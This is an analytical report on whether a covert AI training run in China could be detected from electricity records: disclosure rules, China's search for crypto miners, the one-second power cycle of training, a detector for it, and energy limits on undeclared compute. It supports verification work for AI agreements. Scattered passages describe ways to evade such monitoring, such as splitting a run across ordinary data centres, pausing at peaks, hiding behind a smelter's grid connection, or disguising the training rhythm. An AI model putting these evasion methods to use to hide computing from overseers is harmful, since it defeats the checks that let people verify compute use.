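Inner Mongolia's rules sort market information into three groups. *Public* information goes to everyone. *Open* information (公开信息), despite its name, goes only to the relevant members of the power market. *Specific* information goes to particular members that need it. Gansu's draft rules of November 2025 use the same three groups and apply a 2024 disclosure rule of the National Energy Administration (国家能源局), so other provinces probably use these groups too.

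| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| A user's name, industry and links to other companies through shareholdings | Everyone |
| The city where a user connects, its voltage, registered transformer capacity and maximum demand | Relevant market members |
| Actual load of the whole grid, flows to other grids, average flows on important lines and transformers | Relevant market members, the next day |
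| A user's consumption by time of day, meter details and demand plans | Particular members |

A company that buys or sells power in western Inner Mongolia may therefore see far more than a foreign analyst. It gets the grid's load curve a day later, while the public waits weeks for a monthly total. It may also be able to look up the size of a named data centre's grid connection, which local officials rarely publish. But it cannot see the data centre's consumption by time of day, which could show when a training run took place.

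Some of the open information is specific to a location. Western Inner Mongolia prices electricity separately at each *node*, a point on the grid where power enters or leaves, and members receive the price at every node for every interval. If Ulanqab's load outgrew the capacity of the lines bringing power in, prices there would tend to rise above those elsewhere. Wind output also moves local prices, so this would be a rough signal at best.

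Members also get a daily table of "node distribution factors" for two-hour periods. The name suggests these are the shares by which the dispatch centre spreads the total load over the nodes. If so, a member could roughly estimate the load at each node by multiplying them by the load curve. A gigawatt site would be easy to spot in such a table, unless the dispatch centre left it out.

广东电力交易中心 (2026), Guangdong's power exchange, counts more than 140,000 participants in the province's market, and some of them are surely subsidiaries of foreign companies. But under the Inner Mongolia rules, market members must sign an undertaking that includes a duty of secrecy before they can look anything up, and they may not pass on information without authorisation.

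A data centre in western Inner Mongolia could also avoid registering as a market participant and filing these disclosures by letting the grid company buy power on its behalf. That would be an obvious choice for a site that wanted to avoid attention, though many small businesses do the same for convenience.

Legal limits also apply to the officials and the grid companies' staff. The reporting rules of 2024 require officials to protect the state and commercial secrets they learn through supervision. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires stricter protection for "important data", which each region and sector lists in its own catalogue, and companies need a government security assessment before sending such data abroad. A single data centre's load curve may or may not be listed. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 is broader because it covers data related to national security even if nobody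 has marked them secret. An engineer who gave a foreign researcher the meter readings from a state AI project would be taking a serious risk.

Grid companies must already give other market participants a customer's consumption history if the customer authorises it. A Chinese cloud company that wanted to prove its clusters had stayed on its own work could therefore release years of 15-minute data. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, and five include power monitoring, which could draw on these records. If the state had requisitioned the clusters, however, the owner would hardly be free to consent.

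### The search for cryptocurrency miners

China has already tried to find hidden computing through its power system. Bitcoin miners run specialised chips day and night to earn new coins, so at the meter a mine looks much like an AI training site. The government turned against the industry in May 2021, and the grid companies had strong reasons to help find the mines, which makes the search a very favourable test of their records.

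On 18 June 2021 Sichuan, a province with cheap hydropower, ordered power companies to close 26 suspected cryptocurrency mining projects by the 20th. Officials could move that fast against the large mines because they already had a list of them, as the mines had been ordinary electricity customers.

The remaining mines were harder to find. In September 2021 the state planning commission and other agencies told the power system to monitor abnormal consumption. They also called for monitoring of power plants that delivered less to the grid without a good reason, since such a plant might be feeding a mine over a private line. The same check would work for any hidden load supplied this way, including an AI site.

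Other officials used internet traffic to look for miners instead. Jiangsu's communications regulator identified 4,502 internet addresses taking part in mining and estimated that they used 260,000 kWh a day. That averages 2.4 kW per address, less than a modern mining machine uses at full power. Customers of that size would not be visible on any load curve, and even their own bills would look like those of a small shop.

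Later measurements suggest that much of the industry survived. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put China's share of world Bitcoin mining at about zero in July and August 2021, 22% in September and 21% in January 2022. Cambridge locates miners by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so the sudden recovery probably means that they had been hiding their location during the summer. The 21% is uncertain for the same reason. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), cites Cambridge's estimate that Bitcoin mining worldwide used 120 TWh in 2023. A 21% share of that would be about 25 TWh a year, or an average of nearly 3 GW.

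If that is even roughly right, miners in China kept using several times the power of a big training run for months after a nationwide search that had access to the grid companies' meters. According to a December 2021 CNBC article cited in the EIA report, they spread their machines over many sites so that none stood out, and some took power from small dams outside the main grid. The organisers of an AI training run could not fully copy this, because the chips have to exchange results, but they could split the run among a few dozen ordinary data centres, each with an electricity account and a plausible business.

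The comparison with mining fails on the most important point, the state's aims. Miners had to hide from the grid companies, whereas the organisers of a pooled run would have the companies' help. The lists that officials used to shut down mines would also show the organisers which sites had spare capacity and reliable supply. Mining suggests that Chinese officials could find nearly all of the large computing sites within days, but it gives no reason to think they would tell anyone else.

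A foreign analyst is in much the same position as EIA was with American cryptocurrency miners, many of whom had moved to the United States after the Chinese ban, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. EIA had no meter data it could use to distinguish the miners from millions of other customers, so its staff searched trade publications, company accounts, news stories, the web and mining companies' replies to members of Congress. They found 137 sites. They had the maximum power draw for 101 of these, a total of 10,275 MW, but knew both the location and the capacity of only 52.

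Electricity records helped with only a handful of the mining sites. EIA already collected generation figures from nearly every American power plant, and five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania had produced little until cryptocurrency miners moved in. Their output rose sharply from 2021, and the plants used a growing share of it on site. EIA could link this rise to mining because press articles and company reports had already placed miners at the plants. A similar rise in output at a little-used Chinese power plant beside a data centre would be a clue, if the plant's monthly output were public.

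EIA then tried to get the data directly through a compulsory survey of miners, but dropped it after a company and a trade group sued. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mining sites as an option for the federal government. Even in the United States, with its open courts and free trade press, the statisticians had to start from what miners published about themselves.

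Chinese data centre companies publish a lot too, and Epoch AI's estimates for Ulanqab and Horinger show that this kind of search works for large sites. Operators publish to attract customers, investors and staff. A government that borrowed several companies' chips for a hundred days would have no such reason to publish, so the same search would find the buildings but wouldn't reveal that they were working together.

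## What training looks like at a power meter

A site's load over time gives some clues to what its chips are doing. A large training run's load rises and falls about once a second as its chips work in step. This cycle is much better evidence of training than a load that stays constant day and night, but only fast sensors can record it.

### From a day to a second

The load of a training run is nearly flat over a day. The 936 MW run used as an example earlier, on 500,000 H100-equivalents, would produce a meter reading of about 234 MWh every 15 minutes, day and night. The load would vary slightly as the weather changed the power needed for cooling.

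When a part fails, the run stops, and the operators restart it from the last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the half-trained model. If waiting chips draw a quarter of their maximum, as assumed earlier for idle servers, a ten-minute halt would cut one 15-minute reading from 234 to about 127 MWh, which would be hard to miss. Chips may also have to wait while the system saves a checkpoint (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026, *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*). A 30-second wait would lower a reading by only about 2% and would probably go unnoticed.

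The fastest of these patterns comes from the training steps. In each step, the chips draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) simulates runs with 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second. Computing takes up 55–80% of each step, and power is about 30% lower for the rest. The paper's example run uses 720 MW of IT power, so its load would swing by roughly 216 MW about once a second.

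In an AI training site, the chips' power demand rises and falls together, whereas conventional data centres run many independent jobs whose ups and downs mostly cancel out, according to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Department of Energy. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the swings at training sites start in the racks but also reach the substation and the grid connection, so a sensor outside the site can pick them up.

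Estimates of the cycle's length and depth vary. Krajacic and colleagues cite swings of tens of megawatts and cycles lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. One real load profile they show alternates between 50% and 100% of the site's rated load every second. Very large models may have slower cycles. In Epoch AI's hypothetical run across 23 sites, each update took 4.8 seconds.

### The load from users' requests

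Inference load falls at night and lacks a steady one-second cycle. Chatbot software adds requests to the batch and removes them at every step, so the work keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues model the resulting load as fluctuations spread over many frequencies. Krajacic and colleagues add that inference may run on smaller groups of synchronised servers, which would make the swings smaller.

The daily pattern of power use is becoming less useful for distinguishing training from inference. Ko and Zhu treated inference as small and intermittent, which was reasonable in 2025, but inference in China has since grown to roughly match training. Bulk jobs and AI agents can also fill the quiet hours, so a site that runs at a constant load all night may be training a model or serving many customers.

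Some training might also look like inference, because generating synthetic data and having the model practise on problems consist largely of running the model as it would run for a user.

### A search for the cycle

Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for the one-second cycle and tested it on simulated data centre power. Their method, borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, tracks the cycle as its frequency drifts. Looking for a single fixed frequency doesn't work well, because every training step waits for the slowest chip, and one overheating chip can slow the whole run for hours.

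The detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then picks one frequency per frame to make a path through the 36 frames, and gives the best path a score:

$$V = \frac{1}{36}\max_{\text{paths}}\left[\sum_{j} L_j - \sum_{j} d_j\right].$$

Here $L_j$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen frequency's strength in frame $j$ to the median strength in that frame, and $d_j$ is the number of frequency bins the path has moved since the previous frame. A real training rhythm scores well because it stays strong and its frequency changes slowly. Random fluctuations may be strong in one frame, but a path has to jump between frequencies to follow them, which lowers the score. The detector reports training if $V$ exceeds about 0.91, which happens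 1% of the time at simulated inference sites.

In the simulations, one job used 90% of a site's AI power and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. When the large job was an undisguised training run, the detector caught every run with moderate drift and at least 96% with the most drift the researchers tried. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs that didn't drift, but only 23% at a level of drift where the detector caught them all.

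The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute window, so a site that never trained a model would cause about three false alarms across the 288 windows in a day. An undisguised training run would trigger the detector in at least 276 of those windows. One day of data would therefore be more than enough to tell the two apart. Disguise weakens detection, but the strongest form the researchers found needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, and only 13% of runs that used it went undetected over a day of monitoring.

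These results depend on how realistic the simulation is, because the researchers had no measurements from a large facility. They took their model of training from Ko and Zhu, who had no facility data either but asked researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta to check that the load profiles matched their experience. They built the model of inference themselves, and it has less support. A real inference site may well be more regular than the simulated ones and cause more false alarms.

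*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that Dominion, the utility that serves northern Virginia's data centres, found power swings of about 0.4 cycles a second after an outage. The swings first looked like a grid stability problem, but a year of fast measurements showed that they came from the data centres' normal work. This supports the idea that computing cycles reach the grid, though it doesn't test the detector.

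A regular cycle can have causes other than training. Kimpson and colleagues list scientific programs that repeat the same calculation, bulk inference jobs, and servers dedicated to processing users' prompts. Power management in Nvidia's A100 chip also produces a cycle, which repeats 0.31 to 0.45 times a second. That range includes Dominion's 0.4, but the chips' controllers run independently, so their cycles should mostly cancel out in a large cluster. Outside computing, arc furnaces and particle accelerators caused similar swings on power grids decades ago. A sensor at a substation that supplied both a steelworks and a data centre could pick up swings from either.

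### Which records are fast enough

The detector needs two readings a second, and each must average the power over half a second or less. At one reading a second, Kimpson and colleagues' detection rate fell to 33%, and at one every two seconds the detector did no better than chance. A one-second average covers a whole cycle, so the high and low phases cancel, and the detection rate was only 32% even with 20 readings a second. Some meters filter out fluctuations too fast for them to represent, and these meters would need about 3.4 readings a second.

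Customer meters are far too slow for this, but grid companies also have faster instruments, and some of them could show the cycle.

| Record | Time between readings | What it could show of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly statistics | A month | Its share of a total |
| Customer meter | 15 minutes | Start, end, flat load, long halts |
| Control-room readings | 1–5 seconds | Short halts, and cycles longer than about 2–10 seconds |
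| Synchrophasor | 1/30 to 1/120 of a second | The one-second cycle |
| Waveform recorder | Less than a thousandth of a second | The one-second cycle and much faster effects |

A control-room sensor that reports every second can follow only cycles of two seconds or longer, because it needs at least two readings per cycle. It would miss a typical training rhythm but could capture the 4.8-second updates of Epoch AI's hypothetical run. The largest runs might therefore be the easiest to spot with ordinary equipment. Kimpson and colleagues searched only for cycles shorter than about 3.3 seconds, but the detector could cover slower ones with longer frames.

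Readings taken too slowly can also show a false cycle. At one reading a second, a load that cycles 0.9 times a second appears to rise and fall once every ten seconds. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a case from October 2024, when a Texas cryptocurrency mine seemed to oscillate by 25 MW, 7.5 times a second. A faster recorder at the same site showed that it was actually oscillating by 50 MW, about 23 times a second. Any engineer who found a slow cycle in control-room data would need to check it with a second instrument.

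Synchrophasors are the most promising of these records. They measure the size and timing of the voltage and current at one point on the grid, typically 30, 60 or 120 times a second, and satellite clocks keep distant units synchronised. The technical standard requires them to be accurate for oscillations of up to 2 or 5 cycles a second, depending on the type, so a training rhythm is well within their range. Chinese grid companies use them widely, but mostly at power plants and high-voltage substations, and a substation's readings combine all the sites it supplies. Data from the 500-kilovolt substation at Gui'an, for example, might contain the rhythms of several companies' training runs.

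Waveform recorders are even faster, but they aren't needed to detect the one-second cycle. They produce so much data that grid companies usually save it only when a fault occurs. A training run causes no fault, so its waveform might not be saved.

Grid frequency is the only one of these signals that someone outside the grid companies could measure. When demand changes faster than generators can respond, the frequency of the whole connected grid shifts slightly, and a suitable sensor plugged into any wall socket can record the shift. Ko and Zhu simulated the western North American grid with seven added data centres of 1 GW each, and the one-second rhythm showed up in the frequency. But that grid carried only 60.8 GW and had a natural oscillation close to one cycle a second, which amplified the effect. China Southern Power Grid's area has an average load of more than 190 GW. One site in Guizhou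 would leave a much fainter trace there, mixed with those of every other training site on the grid, so frequency data would probably be of little use.

Future sites may also have weaker cycles for ordinary engineering reasons. Large power swings can disturb the grid and damage generators, so American grid operators have proposed limits on them. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a Texas proposal that would bar a site's load from repeatedly changing by more than 10 MW within five seconds. The example run swings by 216 MW, more than 20 times that limit, so a site running it would have to smooth its load before it reached the grid. Chinese grid companies have the same reasons to ask for smoothing. A weak cycle at a large site would therefore be poor evidence that nobody was training a model there.

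### Energy and the amount of computing

Slow meters still record energy accurately, and every calculation uses some, so in principle the total limits how much computing a site can have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how strict that limit is. They considered an inspector who has a reliable power meter and an operator who declares some of its computing but may be doing more. At any moment the power is

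$$P = rF + P_0,$$

where $F$ is the number of operations a second, $r$ is the energy each one uses, and $P_0$ is the power drawn by everything else, such as idle circuits and cooling. The inspector measures $P$ but doesn't know the other three.

On Nvidia A100 chips, the researchers measured energy use of between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Even after the inspector has confirmed the number format, the energy per operation can vary by a factor of two. The same electricity use is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computing.

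The researchers expressed the result as the largest amount of undeclared computing that could not be ruled out from the meter readings, divided by the most the chip could do in its declared number format. With a meter and a confirmed format, the worst case was 1.16. The figure can exceed one because chips run some formats faster than others. The worst case occurs when the operator has declared 42% of capacity, because declaring less work leaves less of the energy uncertain, while declaring more leaves the chip less time for anything else. The 1.16 is a theoretical ceiling, but in the researchers' experiments up to 0.41 went undetected.

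The ceiling falls to 0.34 if the inspector reruns the declared work on trusted chips to measure its energy use. Also assuming that the undeclared work consists of realistic language-model calculations, with the energy use measured in the tests, lowers it to 0.071, and ruling out the lowest idle power lowers it to 0.059. But the rerun helps only if the inspector knows the monitored chips' clock speed, and there is no practical way to establish that yet. Without the clock speed, the ceiling stays at about 1. All the measurements come from single chips, so the limit for a whole data centre could be different.

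A cloud company's 15-minute meter readings are weak evidence that its chips stayed on its own work, because they are in effect energy totals and would rule out few other uses. They could reveal a change in routine, such as a load that used to fall at night staying flat for a hundred days. The company could then explain the change, truthfully or falsely, as its own training run.

### One job behind several meters

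Comparing fast readings from several sites would give better evidence of pooling than any single meter. In the data-parallel method described earlier, the sites wait for one another before each update. Their loads would therefore rise and fall at the same rate, and if a faulty chip slowed one site, the others would slow down too. Unrelated runs would drift apart. If two runs each cycled about once a second, but at rates that differed by 1%, they would be a full cycle apart after about 100 seconds. Synchrophasors share a clock, so an engineer with data from the substations supplying the sites could check whether the rhythms matched.

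*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a related method that uses ordinary control-room data. It calculates how much of the variation at several substations a single common pattern can explain, and raises an alarm when that share stays high. It worked on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. It is meant to warn grid operators when several sites peak together, so an alarm would not prove that the sites were sharing a job. A grid fault can also make loads move together. In July 2024, one fault in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data centre load to switch to backup power, according to Cheerla. But a fault could not explain two sites keeping the same drifting rhythm for days.

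If an engineer found such a match between a private cloud company's site and a state telecom operator's, it would be strong evidence that chips at both sites were working on one job, and probably the best evidence of pooling that electricity data could provide. It wouldn't show whether the state had ordered the pooling, because the cloud company might be renting the telecom operator's hall, or the two might have a commercial partnership. The lack of a match wouldn't rule out pooling, because some training methods let distant sites exchange results less often, and each site would then keep its own one-second rhythm.

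The rhythm depends on technical choices such as the size of the model and batch, the type of chip and network, and how the operators divide the work. A company and a ministry that made the same choices would produce the same rhythm. To tell them apart, an investigator would need other evidence, such as a contract or an account from someone who worked at the site.

Even questions about the equipment can require the owner's help. Cheerla describes a two-hour oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second in a part of Dominion's network with many data centres. The utility's engineers could follow it closely in their synchrophasor data, but the data centre's owner confirmed the cause, a fault in how its backup power units interacted with the grid.

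## How spare capacity and heavy industry hide a new load

Few investigators will ever see synchrophasor data, so most would have to look for the side effects of a large new load, such as a power shortage, a jump in prices or an unexplained rise in a province's total electricity use. These are hard to detect in China. The country has far more power stations than it needs for most of the year, its western provinces have many smelters and furnaces that draw as much power as a data centre campus, and its newest rules let a computing site take part of its power from its own wind farm.

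### Idle coal plants and unused wind

China had 4.16 terawatts (TW), or 4,160 gigawatts, of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). National demand peaked for the year at 1.56 TW on 7 August. On paper, this capacity could have met that peak more than two and a half times over.

David Fishman, who has followed China's electricity sector for years, thinks power is no obstacle to Chinese AI. Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, reports his estimate that the national reserve margin (capacity beyond peak demand, as a share of that demand) has never fallen below 80–100%. American regional grids typically have about 15%. Fishman says Chinese planners welcome data centres because they "soak up oversupply", and that idle coal plants could fill the gap if demand outran new wind and solar plants.

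The coal figures support that last point. Coal plants made up 31.5% of capacity at the end of June, or about 1.27 TW, and produced 49.7% of China's electricity in the first half of the year, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). China used about 5,100 TWh in those six months, so the coal fleet ran for the equivalent of

$$\frac{0.497 \times 5{,}100\ \text{TWh}}{1.27\ \text{TW}} \approx 2{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

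at full output, out of 4,344. On average almost 0.7 TW of coal capacity was unused. If coal plants had supplied a new 1 GW site for the whole half-year, the fleet would have run about three and a half hours longer.

Coal output would not reveal the site either, because it was falling. The National Energy Administration (国家能源局) reported that coal generation was down from a year earlier by 4.0% in July, 4.6% in August and 1.9% in September. A 1 GW site running entirely on coal would have offset about a tenth of September's fall, the smallest of the three.

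Some of the wind and solar power that plants could deliver also goes unused. Chinese statistics track this *curtailment* through a utilisation rate, the share of available output that is used. *算电协同的战略紧迫性与现实梗阻* (2026), a study by the Chinese credit rating agency Dagong, puts the 2025 rate at 94.3% for wind and 94.8% for solar, down from 95.9% and 96.8% in 2024. *从供给焦虑到需求韧性* (2026), from Peking University's Institute of Energy, puts wind and solar at just over a fifth of generation. That is roughly 2,100 TWh, so the unused output came to around 120 TWh, or 14 GW on average.

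A training site could use only part of that surplus, because the site runs around the clock and much of the surplus comes when the sun is high or the wind is strong. It might still measurably lower curtailment in its province. For example, if a province's wind and solar plants deliver 100 TWh a year at 90% utilisation, they waste about 11 TWh. A 1 GW site that ran on otherwise wasted power for a quarter of the year would raise utilisation to about 92%. A new transmission line or a large set of batteries could have the same effect.

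Beijing also wants new loads in these places. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, notes that the energy plan for 2026–2030 treats computing as a source of demand to connect to clean power, whereas the previous plan treated data centres as infrastructure to build. Of the four regions where solar utilisation fell below 90% in 2025 (Tibet, Qinghai, Xinjiang and Gansu), only Gansu has a computing hub, so Ma slightly overstates the match in arguing that the big western clusters sit where curtailment is highest. Still, an official who saw a gigawatt of new demand in the west would probably conclude that the plan was working.

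A new load would have little visible effect on electricity prices. In Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?*, economist Zhang Shuwei explains that prices don't move much because Chinese generators stand ready to start or stop on the dispatch centre's orders. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies adds that most trading is monthly or annual and that the government wants long-term contracts to cover 90% of transfers. Some provinces have short-term markets, where the Peking University institute reports frequent negative prices. In such a market, a new gigawatt might make a negative price slightly less negative for a few hours. Few people except traders who know the local grid would notice.

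Data centres have spare capacity of their own. Dagong explains that operators usually have two complete power supplies and apply for a connection large enough for every rack at full load. The actual load is often far lower, because customers arrive slowly and servers aren't always busy. An operator can therefore fill a half-empty hall without asking the grid company for more capacity, and an analyst watching for new connections would miss the added load.

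Ample supply thus makes a new load harder to detect in prices, coal output, reports of shortages, and approvals for new power stations or connections. An analyst who finds no strain in these records learns almost nothing about whether a training run is under way, because a gigawatt of new load seldom causes any. Consumption records are unaffected. Whether or not the grid has spare capacity, a new 1 GW site adds the same 0.7 TWh a month to the total for internet data services, and its meter records the same amount.

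### Hot evenings and local shortages

The usable margin is smaller than Fishman's because wind and solar plants make up 2.04 TW of the 4.16 TW, and solar plants produce nothing after dark. China Southern Power Grid's record of 25 May came at 8:21 in the evening. Without wind and solar the country has about 2.12 TW, only 36% above the August peak, and some of that is hydropower, which depends on rain. Hydropower output from larger producers was 18.9% lower in October than a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家统计局：10月份规上工业发电量7940亿千瓦时 同比下降2.1%* (2026). Storage other than pumped hydropower helps a little. China had 167 GW of it at the end of September, which could deliver full power for an average of 2.6 hours.

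In February the China Electricity Council made a similar adjustment. It expected companies to build more than 400 GW of new plant in 2026 but counted only about 100 GW of it as effective capacity. It expected peak demand to grow by roughly the same amount, so by that measure spare capacity would stay about level. 联合资信's *2026年电力行业分析*, a review by another rating agency, calls the 2026 outlook a "tight balance", with peak-hour strain in some areas.

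Eastern Inner Mongolia's load reached 9.36 GW at 10:50 a.m. on 22 July, the fifth record that month, and the grid company acknowledged growing pressure on supply. It had set out measures to use in order, starting with prices that vary by time of day, then appeals to save power, early shifts of demand away from the peak, payments to customers who cut their use and, as a last resort, planned rationing. It was also rushing to finish 12 supply projects and handling new power stations one by one so they could connect sooner.

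A 1 GW training site would have added almost 11% to that record, and the company might well have had to cut off another customer to supply it. Fishman's claim looks too strong for that grid, at least. But such a site would most likely be in Ulanqab or Horinger, which are on the region's western grid, run by a different company.

Loads are much larger in the south. Demand on the southern grid set a record on each of the four days from 25 to 28 May and reached 275 GW, according to press coverage of the 国家能源局 computing figures. The grid and its five provinces had already set 20 load records that year, although annual peaks from 2020 to 2025 had clustered in June and July. The coverage lists data centres that run around the clock, early heat, busy factories, consumer spending and car charging as causes. A 1 GW load would be 0.4% of the peak, and the listed causes would fit the records with or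 without a pooled training run.

By August, electricity demand was reaching record highs across the country. CCTV's *全国用电负荷创新高 电力保供积极应对* (2026) reports that 25 provinces broke their own records and that transfers between provinces and regions passed 278 GW during the summer. Shenzhen alone had 1.4 GW of adjustable capacity spread over more than 14,000 users, so for an hour or two the city could make room for a gigawatt site by having customers use less. 国家能源局 called supply ample everywhere.

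China's planners can't predict summer peak demand closely enough for an outsider to learn anything from its size. In May they expected it to reach around 1,600 GW, 90 GW above the 2025 figure, according to *China Says Summer Power Load May Hit All-Time High Amid Hot Weather* (Lin, 2026). It actually rose by about 50 GW, so the forecast was off by about 40 GW, forty times the load of the site in question.

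Real shortages are also brief, and the organisers of a run could plan around them. In October the China Electricity Council expected supply and demand to balance over the winter, with tight supply at local peaks only if there was a severe cold wave or a fuel shortage. A 100-day run that began in early October would avoid the summer. Operators of a July run could pause the chips for two hours every evening, which would stretch 100 days to about 109. The site's meter would then record a daily dip, but the province would have no unexplained shortage.

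### A gigawatt of aluminium

When power runs short, Chinese officials usually make heavy industry cut back first. Yunnan, for example, made its aluminium smelters cut output in 2022 and 2023 because its hydropower had run low. Smelters are the natural comparison for a training site because they are among the largest single loads in the western provinces and were built there for the same cheap electricity.

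A smelter runs a strong current through rows of cells that hold aluminium oxide in molten salt, and the current separates out the metal. A modern Chinese plant needs about 13,500 kWh per tonne. One that makes 650,000 tonnes a year therefore uses

$$650{,}000\ \text{t} \times 13{,}500\ \text{kWh/t} \approx 8.8\ \text{TWh},$$

an average load of 1 GW. Several Chinese plants are at least that large. The country made about 44 million tonnes in 2024, which works out at 68 GW, or three and a half times the average load of all its computing centres in 2025.

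Ferroalloy furnaces, which make silicon and chromium alloys for steelmaking, are common around Ulanqab, and polysilicon plants, which purify silicon for solar panels, are common across the north-west. The table uses typical consumption figures, and individual plants differ from these by a tenth or more.

| Load | Electricity per tonne | Yearly output that uses 1 GW | Over a day | When electricity gets dearer |
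|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelter | 13,500 kWh | 650,000 t | Flat | Can trim a little for a few hours; a long stop freezes the cells |
| Ferrosilicon furnaces | 8,000 kWh | 1.1 million t | Steps, as furnaces start and stop | Can shut for hours and favour cheap periods |
| Ferrochrome furnaces | 3,300 kWh | 2.7 million t | Steps, as furnaces start and stop | Can shut for hours and favour cheap periods |
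| Polysilicon plant | 55,000 kWh | 160,000 t | Nearly flat | Little change within a day |
| Training site | – | – | Nearly flat | Little change, because idle chips are expensive |

In 15-minute meter data, a smelter and a training site look much alike because both run through the night and respond little to hourly prices. The owner of a large cluster loses more by leaving it idle than by buying power at a high price. Dagong cites an estimate that electricity makes up 60–70% of a data centre's operating costs, which might give operators a reason to shift work to cheaper hours, but that figure can hardly include the chips.

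Ferroalloy furnaces are easier to tell apart from chips. A single furnace might draw 40 MW, so 25 of them would draw a gigawatt, and their owners switch them on and off as prices and orders change. In Ulanqab, where the average load is near 11 GW, furnaces and factories can easily change the city's total by a few hundred megawatts in a week. A new site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 187 MW, too little to stand out from those changes.

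Industry also gives China a flatter load than most countries. Hove points out that China's peaks are "much more modest" than those in the West because factories use a larger share of its power. Industry used 66% of China's electricity in October. A large constant load would raise the overnight minimum less noticeably in a Chinese province with a few smelters, where that minimum is already high, than in a country of homes and offices.

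### The industrial slowdown of autumn 2026

A large industrial sector can also shrink while computing grows. A China Electricity Council official told Xinhua that energy-intensive manufacturing used less electricity in each month from August to October 2026 than a year earlier. Industry as a whole still grew, though slowly. The figures below come from 国家能源局's *8月份全社会用电量再破万亿，负荷创历史新高* (2026), *2026年1-9月全社会用电量同比增长3.9%* (2026) and *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), and the increases are calculated from the growth rates.

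| Month in 2026 | Growth in all consumption | Industry | Increase on a year earlier | Internet data services | Increase on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 1.7% | 606.5 TWh | 15.9 TWh | 10.2 TWh | 2.8 TWh |
| September | 1.2% | 575.1 TWh | 10.2 TWh | 9.8 TWh | 2.6 TWh |
| October | 1.6% | 574.2 TWh | 11.3 TWh | 9.9 TWh | 2.6 TWh |

Industrial electricity use grew by about 4.9% in the first seven months of the year, but by 2.2% from August to October. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, factories would have used about 47 TWh more over those three months, an average of 21 GW. That is about twenty times the load of a 1 GW site, and the slowdown happened while computing demand was rising.

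The council also failed to predict this. By late October it had cut its forecast for the year's growth from 5–6% to 4–4.5%, a difference of about 15 GW. An analyst who compared the national total with a forecast made in July would have found a large deficit and had no reason to suspect an unannounced data centre.

The breakdown by industry shows the new loads much more clearly than the national total does. *前三季度：全社会用电量同比增长3.9%* (廖, 2026) reports that data services and vehicle charging together accounted for 79.4% of the growth in national consumption in September. The total barely moved because everything else was nearly flat.

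The same thing can happen within one province, with fewer plants. In July 2024, Inner Mongolia's manufacturers used 29.1 TWh of electricity. If a 650,000-tonne smelter had closed and a 1 GW training site had opened that month, the region's total electricity use would not have changed. Manufacturing use would have fallen by 2.6%, which few readers would notice, but use in services would have risen by a sixth.

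Such a swap is plausible because a closed smelter leaves behind a grid connection that few other customers could use. Cryptocurrency miners moved onto the site of an old Alcoa smelter in Rockdale, Texas, for its connection. In China, the next sites to become vacant might be solar factories. The Peking University institute describes idle capacity and heavy losses across the solar industry after years of overbuilding. Closing one 100,000-tonne polysilicon plant would free about 630 MW, two-thirds of what the training run on 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw.

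Inner Mongolia's electricity consumption rose 8.3% in the first three quarters of 2026, among the fastest rates in the country. If its monthly use is still near the 45 TWh of July 2024, that growth is about 5 GW, and an unannounced gigawatt would account for a fifth of it. In the central provinces, where use grew by only 0.9%, a gigawatt would be harder to mistake for ordinary growth, but a cool summer there can still hide a load that size.

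An analyst could try to subtract heavy industry from a province's electricity total by using production figures, counting 13,500 kWh for each tonne of aluminium and doing the same for other metals. This works fairly well for aluminium. A province that smelts 6 million tonnes a year needs about 9.2 GW to do so, and a 2% error in the consumption figure would be less than 0.2 GW. Ferroalloys make the method unreliable, because a tonne of ferrosilicon takes more than twice the electricity of a tonne of ferrochrome, and a modest error in the mix of products could hide a gigawatt of new load.

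So a smelter's load can hide a data centre's in a province's total electricity use, peak load and power exports to other provinces. It can't hide it in the figures for internet data services or at the data centre's own meter, and a fast sensor at the site would pick up the training cycle. The exception is a cluster that a metals company hosts behind its own grid connection. The grid company would probably count the cluster's electricity use under non-ferrous metals, where a gigawatt is the load of one more plant.

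### Wind farms wired to server halls

Direct supply uses a dedicated line from a wind or solar plant to a user, so some of the user's electricity doesn't pass through the grid company's main meter. By the end of September 2026, 24 provinces had issued rules for direct supply, and 12 computing projects had been approved, more than a tenth of all approvals, according to China's National Energy Administration.

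The national notice that opened the scheme in May 2025 covered projects with a single user. The user may stay connected to the public grid, but each year the project must use at least 60% of its generation on site, and that power must meet at least 30% of the user's consumption. A May 2026 policy lets several users share a project and names computing facilities as a priority.

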